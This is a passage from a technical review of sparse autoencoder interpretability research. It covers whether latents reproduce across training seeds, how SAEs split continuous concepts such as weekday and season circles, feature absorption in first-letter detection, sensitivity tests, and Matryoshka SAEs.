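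They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. By this definition, 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the rest reappeared in some runs but not others. (A separate comparison across models gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setup, so the shares are probably accurate only to within several percentage points.)

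Unstable latents mostly detected spelling. Their labels typically described words that begin with "wr" or words that contain "cran", while stable latents had labels such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of the labels for stable ones. Given only the labels, OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

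To measure how much each group mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and passed the result through the rest of GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). Even so, removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

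This is reassuring if the goal is to describe what the model usually does. It is less reassuring for an audit, because an average over ordinary text gives little weight to a latent that rarely fires, even if it matters a great deal when it fires.

As Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, or about 1,300 latents. The stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens.

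The type of SAE made a larger difference:

| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity at once. These results support Paulo and Belrose's comparison of L1 and TopK, and their finding that agreement falls as the number of active latents rises. Among SAEs with about 60 active latents, the more stable ones also reconstructed the activations less accurately.

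The effect of dictionary size was less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 latents to 65,536, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Gemma 2 2B was the most stable of their three models, with at most 4.2% of latents unstable at any layer or dictionary size they tried.

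### When runs share a space but not its directions

A latent can fail to reappear because the new SAE has missed that part of the activation space, or because it has divided the same part differently. Suppose one run has three latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). The latents within each run are perpendicular to one another, and both runs span the same three dimensions, but the highest similarity between a latent in one run and a latent in the other is 0.67. With a matching threshold of 0.7, the two runs would appear to share no latents.

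Gerasimov and colleagues find signs of this in GPT-2. Unstable latents effectively filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, while an equal number of stable ones filled about 620. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents captured the unstable latents of another run almost as well as those of the first. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run also worked about equally well in others.

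The unstable latents from different runs lie in roughly the same subspace, but that subspace is large, with 450 of the 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction. The overlap is more meaningful where it holds for far fewer dimensions.

To show that shared subspaces can produce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dataset with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had random directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane (the "rank 2" part of the data). Each input was the sum of eight features, each with strength 1. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features with nearly every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

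Any three directions in the plane are linearly dependent, which violates the spark condition when two of them can be active together. Different runs can therefore learn different directions.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 25% reappearance rate, though. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, a latent matches any direction within 46 degrees of it, so four evenly spaced latents would match every direction in the plane. The 25% rate suggests that many of the unstable latents also point partly out of the plane and mix in other features.

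The 20 features were still present in the data as separate directions. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by taking inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracting the contribution of the stable latents, and clustering what remained. They had to know how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a language model. But the result shows that an unstable latent can be a poor approximation of a real feature.

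The researchers do not claim that all instability in real models arises this way. It could also arise when a concept varies continuously and so has no natural set of directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the related prediction that starting weights and training penalties will largely determine whether runs agree on single directions, but will matter less for whether they agree on subspaces.

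An inventory requires more than agreement on a subspace. If two auditors agree that some 450 dimensions contain information about spelling but list different latents for it, they still cannot agree on which spelling patterns the model represents.

### Plausible labels from a random network

Instead of comparing runs, researchers can check whether the latents make sense to people, but this check is weak. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) whose weights were still random. The latents still received plausible automatic labels, although these networks had learned nothing.

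Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with a randomly initialised GPT-2. Many latents again had labels that accurately predicted when the latent would fire. This is probably because even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a latent can fire reliably on a particular word. But the share of latents that reappeared across seeds fell sharply and most were unstable, while SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group across a wide range of similarity thresholds.

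The random network also processed text, but its SAEs did not agree, so regularities in the text alone do not explain why different SAEs find the same directions in GPT-2. Training must have put some structure into GPT-2's activations that the SAEs find repeatedly. However, that structure could still reflect the statistics of language more than the units GPT-2 computes with.

### Attempts to make runs agree

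One can train many SAEs and pool the latents that reappear often into a single SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. On standard benchmarks, its average label score was higher (0.85 compared with 0.82), but it scored slightly worse on two tests of removing or changing one concept without affecting others.

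Pooling makes a dictionary more dependable by leaving out features that appear in only some runs. That is sensible for many purposes, but an inventory needs those features too. During the brief training, some of the chosen latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) required each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with a small deviation allowed. In practice, it averaged the centres of clusters of activations. On DINOv2, an image model, this raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 for TopK SAEs to 0.93, with almost no loss of accuracy.

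But every run began with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training started. Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of this shared start from that of the constraint. The table gives the average distance between matched directions, which is 1 minus their similarity:

| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
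| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

An ordinary TopK SAE with the shared start was more consistent than the archetypal one. When Brzozowski and Chung instead gave archetypal SAEs random starts on Pythia, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while the distance for ordinary TopK SAEs fell to 0.17. In this setting, the archetypal constraint made the runs converge more slowly.

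They used one set of hyperparameters, one class of images and one layer of a small language model, so the constraint might still help elsewhere. But their broader distinction seems right, because two runs that finish close together are evidence about the data only if they started far apart.

In *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) number the latents and train the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group starting from the first, and so on. This stops two runs from listing the same latents in different orders. Researchers already match latents before comparing them, though, so order alone cannot account for the disagreement they measure. Any real gain would have to come from the extra pressure on the early latents to be broadly useful. HierarchicalTopK, which works on a similar principle, reduced the unstable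 share from 9.8% to 2.8% with a small loss of accuracy.

**Constraints on the encoder.** In an ordinary SAE, nothing ties a latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction. Brzozowski and Chung fix the dot product of the two at 1 for every latent. This nearly eliminated dead latents, and on Gemma 2 2B it made runs with different random starting weights more similar from early in training.

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE, which they added one after another. They first allowed negative activations, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty that pushes latents that are active together to be more nearly perpendicular, as the restricted isometry property requires. The last change was an encoder that refines its choice of latents over five steps. They call the versions with the penalty "identifiable" SAEs. On Pythia-160M,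 with 40 active latents, they measured agreement on both the directions and the latents active for a given input:

| SAE | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 40% | 0.166 |
| With negative activations | 0.873 | 63% | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.858 | 53% | 0.179 |
| With the multistep encoder as well | 0.797 | 38% | 0.148 |

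The overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. An overlap of 40% means about 23 of the 40 active latents are the same, and 63% means about 31.

The simplest change improved stability the most, but no version describes an input the same way in every training run. The full version had been almost perfectly reproducible on simpler synthetic data, with an overlap of 99.7%, but on Pythia it was slightly less stable than the ordinary TopK SAE. It also had the lowest error of the four, and from this combination Nelson and colleagues infer that its main remaining obstacle is optimisation, not a limit on what its encoder can express.

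### Why agreement is not enough

A canonical dictionary has to be reproducible, since two different lists cannot both be the only correct one. But reproducibility is not enough. A language model's neurons are reproducible, because anyone who lists them for a given layer gets the same list, and they are complete, because their values give the layer's activation exactly. However, they are not atomic, since a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

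Principal components have a similar weakness. On a fixed set of activations, PCA returns the same directions every time, apart from their signs and any exact ties. But those directions depend heavily on the data, and few of them remained when Peng and colleagues changed the mixture of texts. Some older dictionary learning methods also find reproducible directions but leave out a great deal. In the comparison by Fel and colleagues, one of these methods reached a similarity of 0.93 between runs but explained only 55% of the variance.

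Runs can also agree because they used the same seed. If the data and its order are the same too, two SAEs should end up with essentially the same dictionary, and their agreement is not evidence about the model. This problem can be hard to notice in published work. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection for Gemma 2, had started from the same seed. Another group had used that collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and the matching probably worked partly because of the shared seed.

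SAEs trained from different seeds can agree because they share a bias, even when their features are wrong. SAEs with an L1 penalty are the most reproducible type in the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, but that penalty also encourages them to absorb and merge features. In the toy model of Anders and colleagues, L1-trained SAEs often agreed with one another on pairs of features but were wrong about the features that generated the data. Similarly, TopK SAEs agree more when fewer latents are active, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active latents can force an SAE to mix correlated features.

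Still, agreement between runs that start from different random weights is evidence that they recovered the true features. In the constructed data of Song and colleagues, similarity between runs tracked similarity to the true features but tended to be lower. A dictionary of 80 latents for 800 features had a similarity of 0.60 between runs and 0.75 to its best matches among the true features. High agreement in that setting was therefore a conservative sign of good recovery. However, these SAEs had the correct number of active latents, which researchers cannot guarantee for a real model.

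Matches between runs are stronger evidence the less the runs share, for instance when they differ in training text, dictionary size or type of sparsity as well as seed. Peng and colleagues found such matches between dictionaries trained on different texts.

A latent that passes all these tests is a reliable entry in the list, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. An auditor who kept only the reproducible latents would lose many of the rare ones, which agree least between runs. Keeping every latent from every run would preserve more of the rare ones, but the auditor would need another way to tell which latents correspond to features of the model.

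## Concepts that vary continuously

Comparing dictionaries latent by latent assumes that the model has separate features. That is reasonable for something like Arabic script, but temperature has no obvious division into features. One could divide it into hot and cold, into seven words from "freezing" to "burning", or into single degrees, and no division is more correct than the others. Age and colour have the same problem. There are exactly seven days of the week, but a model might also represent the time that passes between one day and the next.

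An SAE can represent some continuous quantities with a single latent. If the model represents temperature along one fixed direction, for example, the latent can represent every temperature by how strongly it fires. Quantities are harder to represent when the direction changes with the value, as with colors or months, where one value is not a stronger version of another.

### Circles for days and months

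The best-known early example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). Using a test based on SAEs, the paper found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week, and the months, as points around a circle. This takes two dimensions, since on a single line the last day of the week would be far from the first, and Sunday has to be next to Monday as well as Saturday. The paper also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Saturday.

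Counting latents can mislead when a concept varies continuously. Suppose a model represents the time of year on a circle of radius 1, with midwinter at (1, 0), midspring at (0, 1), midsummer at (−1, 0) and midautumn at (0, −1). An SAE has four latents for this circle and can activate only one at a time. If all dates are equally common, it reconstructs the circle best when the latents are evenly spaced, for instance at those four points. Each latent then covers a quarter of the year, and a researcher would probably label them winter, spring, summer and autumn.

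Halfway between midwinter and midspring, the activation is (0.71, 0.71). The best that either neighbouring latent can do is to fire at 0.71, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. More latents reduce the error:

| Latents | Days covered by each | Largest squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 46 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 23 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With eight latents, the spring latent might split into early spring and late spring. Both latents would fire reliably and have accurate labels. But the model still has one concept, the time of year, and the number of latents for it depends on how much of the dictionary's capacity is available. The boundaries between latents are also arbitrary, since rotating all eight directions by ten degrees leaves the average error unchanged.

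If two latents can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct every date exactly. A finer division would still lower an L1 penalty, because the penalty for the date halfway between midwinter and midspring is 1.41 with two latents and only 1 with a latent of its own.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the usual model of activations to cover such cases. In the usual model, each feature adds some multiple of a fixed direction. In theirs, each concept adds a point from a shape of its own:

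$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input. Each concept $i$ has a manifold $\mathcal{M}_i$ (roughly, a smooth curve or surface) that fills only a few dimensions of the activation space, and the point $m_i$ on it gives the concept's current value. For example, the activation for a sentence about a warm evening in April could be the sum of points on a temperature curve, a time-of-day circle and a time-of-year circle. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, this reduces to the usual model.

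An SAE captures a shape if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. The group can have no more latents than the number of dimensions the shape spans, so a circle would need two. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised encoder will use such a group if the dictionary contains one and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a circle, the cosine similarity between any two directions must be below 1/3. The proof allows negative activations, which most SAEs do not. If activations can't be negative, two latents can cover only part of a circle centred on zero, and at least three are needed to cover all of it.

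In tiling, each latent covers one patch of the shape, as in the seasons example. In dilution, many latents fire at each point and their patches overlap heavily, so neither a compact group nor a clean set of patches describes the shape. The latents together still preserve the shape, but no single latent reveals it. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst case for interpretation.

*Structuring Sparsity*, a later paper on image models, explains why an SAE would tile a continuous concept. A sparsity limit counts each latent separately, so representing one concept with a group of latents uses several of the allowed activations. Activating one latent that is roughly right for the current value uses only one. As the limit tightens, many local latents become the better choice.

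Bhalla and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They built 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed them at random in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active on each input. To measure how well an SAE captured each shape, they picked the few latents whose directions best fitted it and calculated how much of the shape those latents reconstructed.

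Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, the SAEs diluted the shapes. This peak is a little surprising because the shapes fill about 2.6 dimensions on average, so representing four of them exactly should take ten or eleven active latents. Another analysis of the same data, based on which latents fire together, found the clearest groups with roughly 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to that estimate. The best sparsity seems to depend on the measure, although both measures got worse at the extremes.

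### Results in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for nine concepts, mostly using simple templates such as "They are 40 years old." The activations for days of the week formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for about 900 colours a bowl. Temperature, age, formality and sentence length formed lines. The last four are weaker examples because a single latent could represent a line if it were straight enough.

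None of the five types of SAE trained on ordinary text, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, captured the shapes compactly. The reconstruction of a concept kept improving as more latents were included, and it levelled off only when their number was well above the number of dimensions the shape fills, as dilution predicts.

Individual latents responded to limited ranges of values. For days of the week, different latents were most active around different days. For years, most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. An auditor looking for a "1987" latent might therefore find none, although a few latents together would identify the year.

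To check that the shapes affect what the model writes, the researchers moved an activation step by step along each one. In one test, the prompt gave a temperature in degrees, followed by "which is". As the activation moved along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and in a sensible order. The researchers found similar changes for colours and days.

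So the model's output depends on where an activation lies along these shapes. It is less clear whether the points in between represent anything, because a gradual move between the activations for Wednesday and Thursday could change the output gradually even if the model has only two separate states.

The same picture would explain why changing one latent often has disappointing effects. Adding one unit of "winter" to a midspring date moves the activation from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which isn't on the circle and doesn't correspond to any date.

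### Grouping latents by when they fire

If an SAE has divided a concept among many latents, a researcher could try to put them back together. The obvious approach, clustering similar decoder directions, may not group the latents for times of year, because the midwinter and midsummer latents point in opposite directions and the midwinter and midspring latents are perpendicular.

Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents fire together. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 10% of inputs should both fire on about 1%. Two latents that cover different patches of one circle would fire together less often than that, and two that jointly span a circle would do so more often. The researchers fit an Ising model, a method from physics for describing many interacting on-off units. It gives the odds that latent $i$ is active once the states of all the other latents are known:

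$$\log\frac{P(\text{latent } i \text{ on})}{P(\text{latent } i \text{ off})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if latent $j$ is active and −1 if it is not. The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Capture should therefore give positive couplings, tiling should give negative ones, and dilution should give a mixture. The method groups latents with strong couplings of either sign, then checks that each group's activations fill only a few dimensions.

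On the synthetic data, the groups matched the true shapes well. For Llama, the researchers compared five measures of how closely latents are related, in a small test of nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and a simpler measure of co-firing separated the three concepts most clearly, while decoder similarity failed to separate them. The full method, run on one SAE without labels, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

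Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround and say it is unreliable when latents respond to several things. Rare latents would also be hard to group. If two latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they would fire together by chance only once in 100 million tokens, so it takes a very large amount of text to show that they do so less often than that.

### Fitting whole shapes

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, change the autoencoder instead. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each, and the sparsity limit counts active blocks rather than active latents:

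$$\min_z\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - zD\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_{2,0}$$

The last term is the number of blocks in use, and the values within an active block can be anything, including negative. A single block with two directions can represent the whole year exactly. The overall size of its values shows how strongly the concept is present, and their proportions show the date. Rotating the two directions within their plane changes nothing, so the choice of axes is arbitrary and the unit is the plane itself.

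On synthetic sums of shapes, three versions of this method reconstructed 93% to 97% of each shape's variance from a single block, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. On DINOv3, an image model, blocks used about three dimensions on average even when Fel and colleagues allowed them 16.

A clear example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with a well-known family of curve-detecting neurons. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and earlier SAEs split the range into even more pieces. But a single block stayed active at every orientation and represented all of them as one closed loop. Three wave patterns, repeating once, twice and three times per full turn, made up 89% of the block's variation.

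Fel and colleagues tested only image models, and they suspect that blocks would fit language poorly without further changes. A good fit also wouldn't show that a concept is continuous, because a block would fit seven separate points in a plane as well as it fits a full circle. In the case of the seven points, the list would have one entry where the model has seven.

### Are the curves or the atoms basic?

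The argument for treating shapes as the basic units is strongest where dictionaries disagree. If the model represents the time of year as a circle, only the circle is a property of the model, and the number of latents, their widths and their boundaries all come from the SAE. An inventory could then list the circle once and record a position on it. Such a circular representation would explain why splitting has no natural end, and perhaps why SAEs trained from different seeds can find the same subspace but different directions within it.

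Bhalla and colleagues found some direct support for this. Across different SAEs on Llama, the decoder directions aligned weakly, as did the activations on random text, but the activations aligned strongly on inputs that varied along one of the known shapes. This is partly expected, because any SAE that reconstructs a circle accurately must preserve it in some form. Tiling can't explain all of the disagreement between seeds. Rotated tilings of a circle would still match at the usual threshold, so the unmatched latents must differ in some other way or come from shapes that fill more dimensions.

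Peng and colleagues, who theorize that activations are sparse sums of atoms, reply that separate atoms can produce curves too. They took 12 month-related latents from their largest Gemini dictionary and recorded their activation values on all 366 dates, such as "April 9". They ignored the decoder directions, so any shape had to come from how the latents fired. A PCA plot of these values showed curved structure like that of the original embeddings. Eight colour latents gave a similar result on 374 strong colours.

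Suppose, for example, that a model has four separate atoms for the seasons, and each fades out as the next fades in. Midwinter gives the activation values (1, 0, 0, 0), a date halfway to midspring gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and midspring gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The two main components of this data are winter minus summer and spring minus autumn. Plotted on those two axes, the year forms a closed loop, although the model has only four features. The loop runs from (1, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), then on to (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to the start.

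This shows that a curve in a plot doesn't rule out atoms, but it doesn't show that the curve arises from atoms, because an SAE that had tiled a real circle would produce almost the same activation values. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents and filtered the colours after exploring the data, and they used embedding models rather than the residual streams that Bhalla and colleagues studied.

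Varying the dictionary size could help separate the two views. One would train larger and larger SAEs on the same model, with enough active latents at each size, and count the latents for one concept. If the concept consists of atoms, the count should level off, and the latents should cover the same values with every seed. If it is continuous, the latents should keep getting narrower, and their boundaries should move from one seed to the next. Rare atoms would complicate the count, because a date like 25 December could well have its own feature.

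A second test is therefore needed to check whether the model itself uses the values in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran this test on weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation around the circle at a constant speed in layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect came in steps, changing little near each of the seven days and rapidly between them. When they did the same in layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. Bhalla and colleagues' smooth steering results came from layer 19, so they are weak evidence of a continuous concept.

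Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would produce activations between the weekdays. Engels and colleagues had found that early times of day move a weekday's representation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this, but the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the weekday activations formed seven clusters with none in between.

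The weekday circle thus looks like seven discrete states arranged in a circle, which fits the atomic view better than the continuous one. But weekdays are probably the most favourable case for the atomic view, since English has seven words for them and writers almost never need anything in between. Colour and temperature would be a harder test, because people write about intermediate values.

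## Tests against categories and facts known in advance

Some researchers test latents against a property that anyone can check, such as the first letter of a word or the piece on a chess square, because agreement between dictionaries doesn't show that their latents match anything outside the dictionaries. They look for a latent that fires exactly when the property holds. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are.

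A researcher needs high precision to infer from an active latent that a property is present, and high recall to infer from an inactive latent that it is absent.

### First letters

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples of naming a word's first letter, followed by a new word. The model is good at this, so it must represent first letters somewhere. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations. They then searched Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe, and compared the two on words not used to train the probe.

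No SAE matched the probe. The letter latents had high precision and low recall when few latents were active, and low precision and high recall when many were. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, although rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. These values are well below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated for the same model, so the sparsity that suits letters may not suit other features.

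One SAE for layer 3 has a latent that looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", which the model can spell, and a latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a similarity of 0.12 to the probe's letter direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the letter direction. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for S, relative to other letters, by more than 6 units, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Removing only the part of the latent outside the letter direction had no significant effect.

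To count such cases, they first collected the latents that jointly detect each letter, adding another as long as it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that an ordinary split between "l" and "L" did not count as a failure. They then looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were off. A word counted as absorption if one other latent mattered far more than the rest for the model's answer and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

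The absorption rate was higher in the larger dictionaries and when fewer latents were active. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rates are probably underestimates, because they leave out words where several latents share the letter direction and words where the main latent fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17, when the model has already copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt.

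**Reading an inactive latent.** Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 words start with S, and a latent for words starting with S has a precision and recall of 0.8. It is off on 9,000 words, of which 200 start with S, so inferring that a word does not start with S because the latent is off is right about 98% of the time. But the errors are concentrated on certain words. The latent probably misses "short" nearly every time the word appears, so checking it on more sentences containing "short" would only repeat the error. A general latent for deception could similarly be off on one common kind of deception that has its own latent.

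Absorption would also limit how well latents can be used to control a model. Chanin and colleagues turned off the latent for a word's true first letter and turned on the latent for a randomly chosen letter. With the best SAEs, these edits changed the model's answer substantially on average, but the effect ranged from a complete change for some words to none for others. The edits worked better with the smaller dictionaries.

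### Texts that a latent should recognise

First letters are convenient to test but of little interest in themselves. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for missed cases without choosing any categories. For each latent, they collected 15 passages on which it fires and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

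They applied this to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents. Most latents scored well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. A researcher who looked only at passages that activate these latents would miss these failures.

Some passages might have failed to activate a latent because GPT-4.1-mini wrote passages that didn't fit. To check, people compared 62 of the failed passages with examples that did activate the latent, without knowing whether the passage they were judging had failed. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the latent. So most of the failures seem to come from the latents.

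Labels may make latents look even less sensitive. In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave the language model an automatic label for each latent, and the latent then activated less often on the passages the model wrote. They think some labels were too general. A label such as "harmful requests" could cover many texts on which the latent never fires, even if its sensitivity is high.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million, where the average latent missed about one similar passage in seven. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven types of SAE compared, and rose when more latents could be active.

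These figures describe only fairly common and simple latents. Tian and colleagues excluded any latent that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, or that often failed to fire on shortened versions of its own examples. This removed 51% of the latents they sampled at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. Nobody knows how sensitive the rest are, and they include the rare latents that an auditor might care about most.

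### Prefixes, cities and species

Peng and colleagues predict that a large enough SAE will have latents for both general and specific categories. They tested this on their two embedding models with three sets of labels:

| Items | Number | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 200,000 | 26 first letters and 216 two-letter beginnings |
| Cities | 69,182 | 6 continents and 87 countries |
| Species | 123,495 | 499 groups on six levels, from kingdom to genus |

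For every category and each of the nine dictionary sizes, they picked the latent and threshold with the best F1 score on half of the data and measured the score on the other half. At each level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in the dictionary with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The number of cases where a category and its parent both had a good latent also increased with dictionary size.

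The latent for words starting with "a" misses many of them in mid-sized dictionaries but fewer in the largest one. In the largest dictionary, it fires on 95% of words starting with "ab", and a separate "ab" latent fires on 75%, so at least 70% of these words activate both. Under absorption, the "a" latent would not fire on words that activate the "ab" latent. For some other letters, recall also fell in mid-sized dictionaries and rose again in the largest.

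This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in wider dictionaries. One possible reason is that Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents in larger dictionaries. The evidence for this is that the dip for "a" disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had as many active latents as the largest. Chanin and colleagues also reproduced absorption without an L1 penalty, using a BatchTopK SAE on constructed data, but their limit of two active latents was slightly too low for data that averaged about 2.1 active features. The models also differ, since Peng and colleagues used embedding models.

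The conflict with Tian and colleagues is easier to resolve, because they averaged over the latents in a dictionary, while Peng and colleagues chose the best latent for each category. A larger dictionary could keep all the good latents of a smaller one and still have a lower average because its additional latents are less reliable.

Recovery can improve on average while individual latents still have exceptions. Peng and colleagues count a category as recovered if its F1 score is above 0.6, which a latent can reach while missing more than a third of the cases. The largest dictionary also has 256 times as many latents to choose from as the smallest. Testing on separate data guards against picking a latent that fits only one sample by chance, but a larger dictionary is still more likely to include a latent that happens to fit.

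The city test shows another reason why a latent might be inactive. Peng and colleagues embedded questions about each city, such as which continent it is in, because no dictionary of any size reliably detected the continent from the city's name alone. Perhaps the embedding of a bare name doesn't represent the continent strongly, although the model can evidently supply it in response to a question. In that case, an inactive latent would accurately reflect the activation, but it wouldn't show that the model doesn't know where the city is.

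### Matryoshka SAEs

If absorption comes from the training objective, changing that objective might reduce it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) nests several dictionaries inside one another. Each one, from the smallest to the full dictionary, has to reconstruct the activation by itself, as in the ordered SAEs of Wang, Quach and colleagues.

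The "short" example shows why this could help. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular features of strength 1, and only the general latent is in the smallest group. If absorption turns that latent off on "short", the group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the latent stays on, the error is 1. The full dictionary reconstructs the word perfectly either way, so absorption adds 1 to the total error. It also reduces the sum of the latent activations from 2 to 1.41, which lowers the L1 penalty by 0.59 times the penalty weight. If both reconstruction errors count equally, absorption lowers the total loss only when that weight is above about 1.7.

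However, if both latents are in the smallest group, training favors absorption, just as it does in an ordinary SAE. The small groups also have the usual problems of small dictionaries, such as a "pet" latent that includes part of the dog and cat directions.

Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduced absorption, along with splitting and composition, when tested on Gemma 2 2B with SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises the results. Matryoshka SAEs also did best or nearly best at detecting concepts with a few latents and at removing a chosen concept. Their results stayed level or improved as the dictionaries grew, and they reconstructed the activations about as well as other types of SAE.

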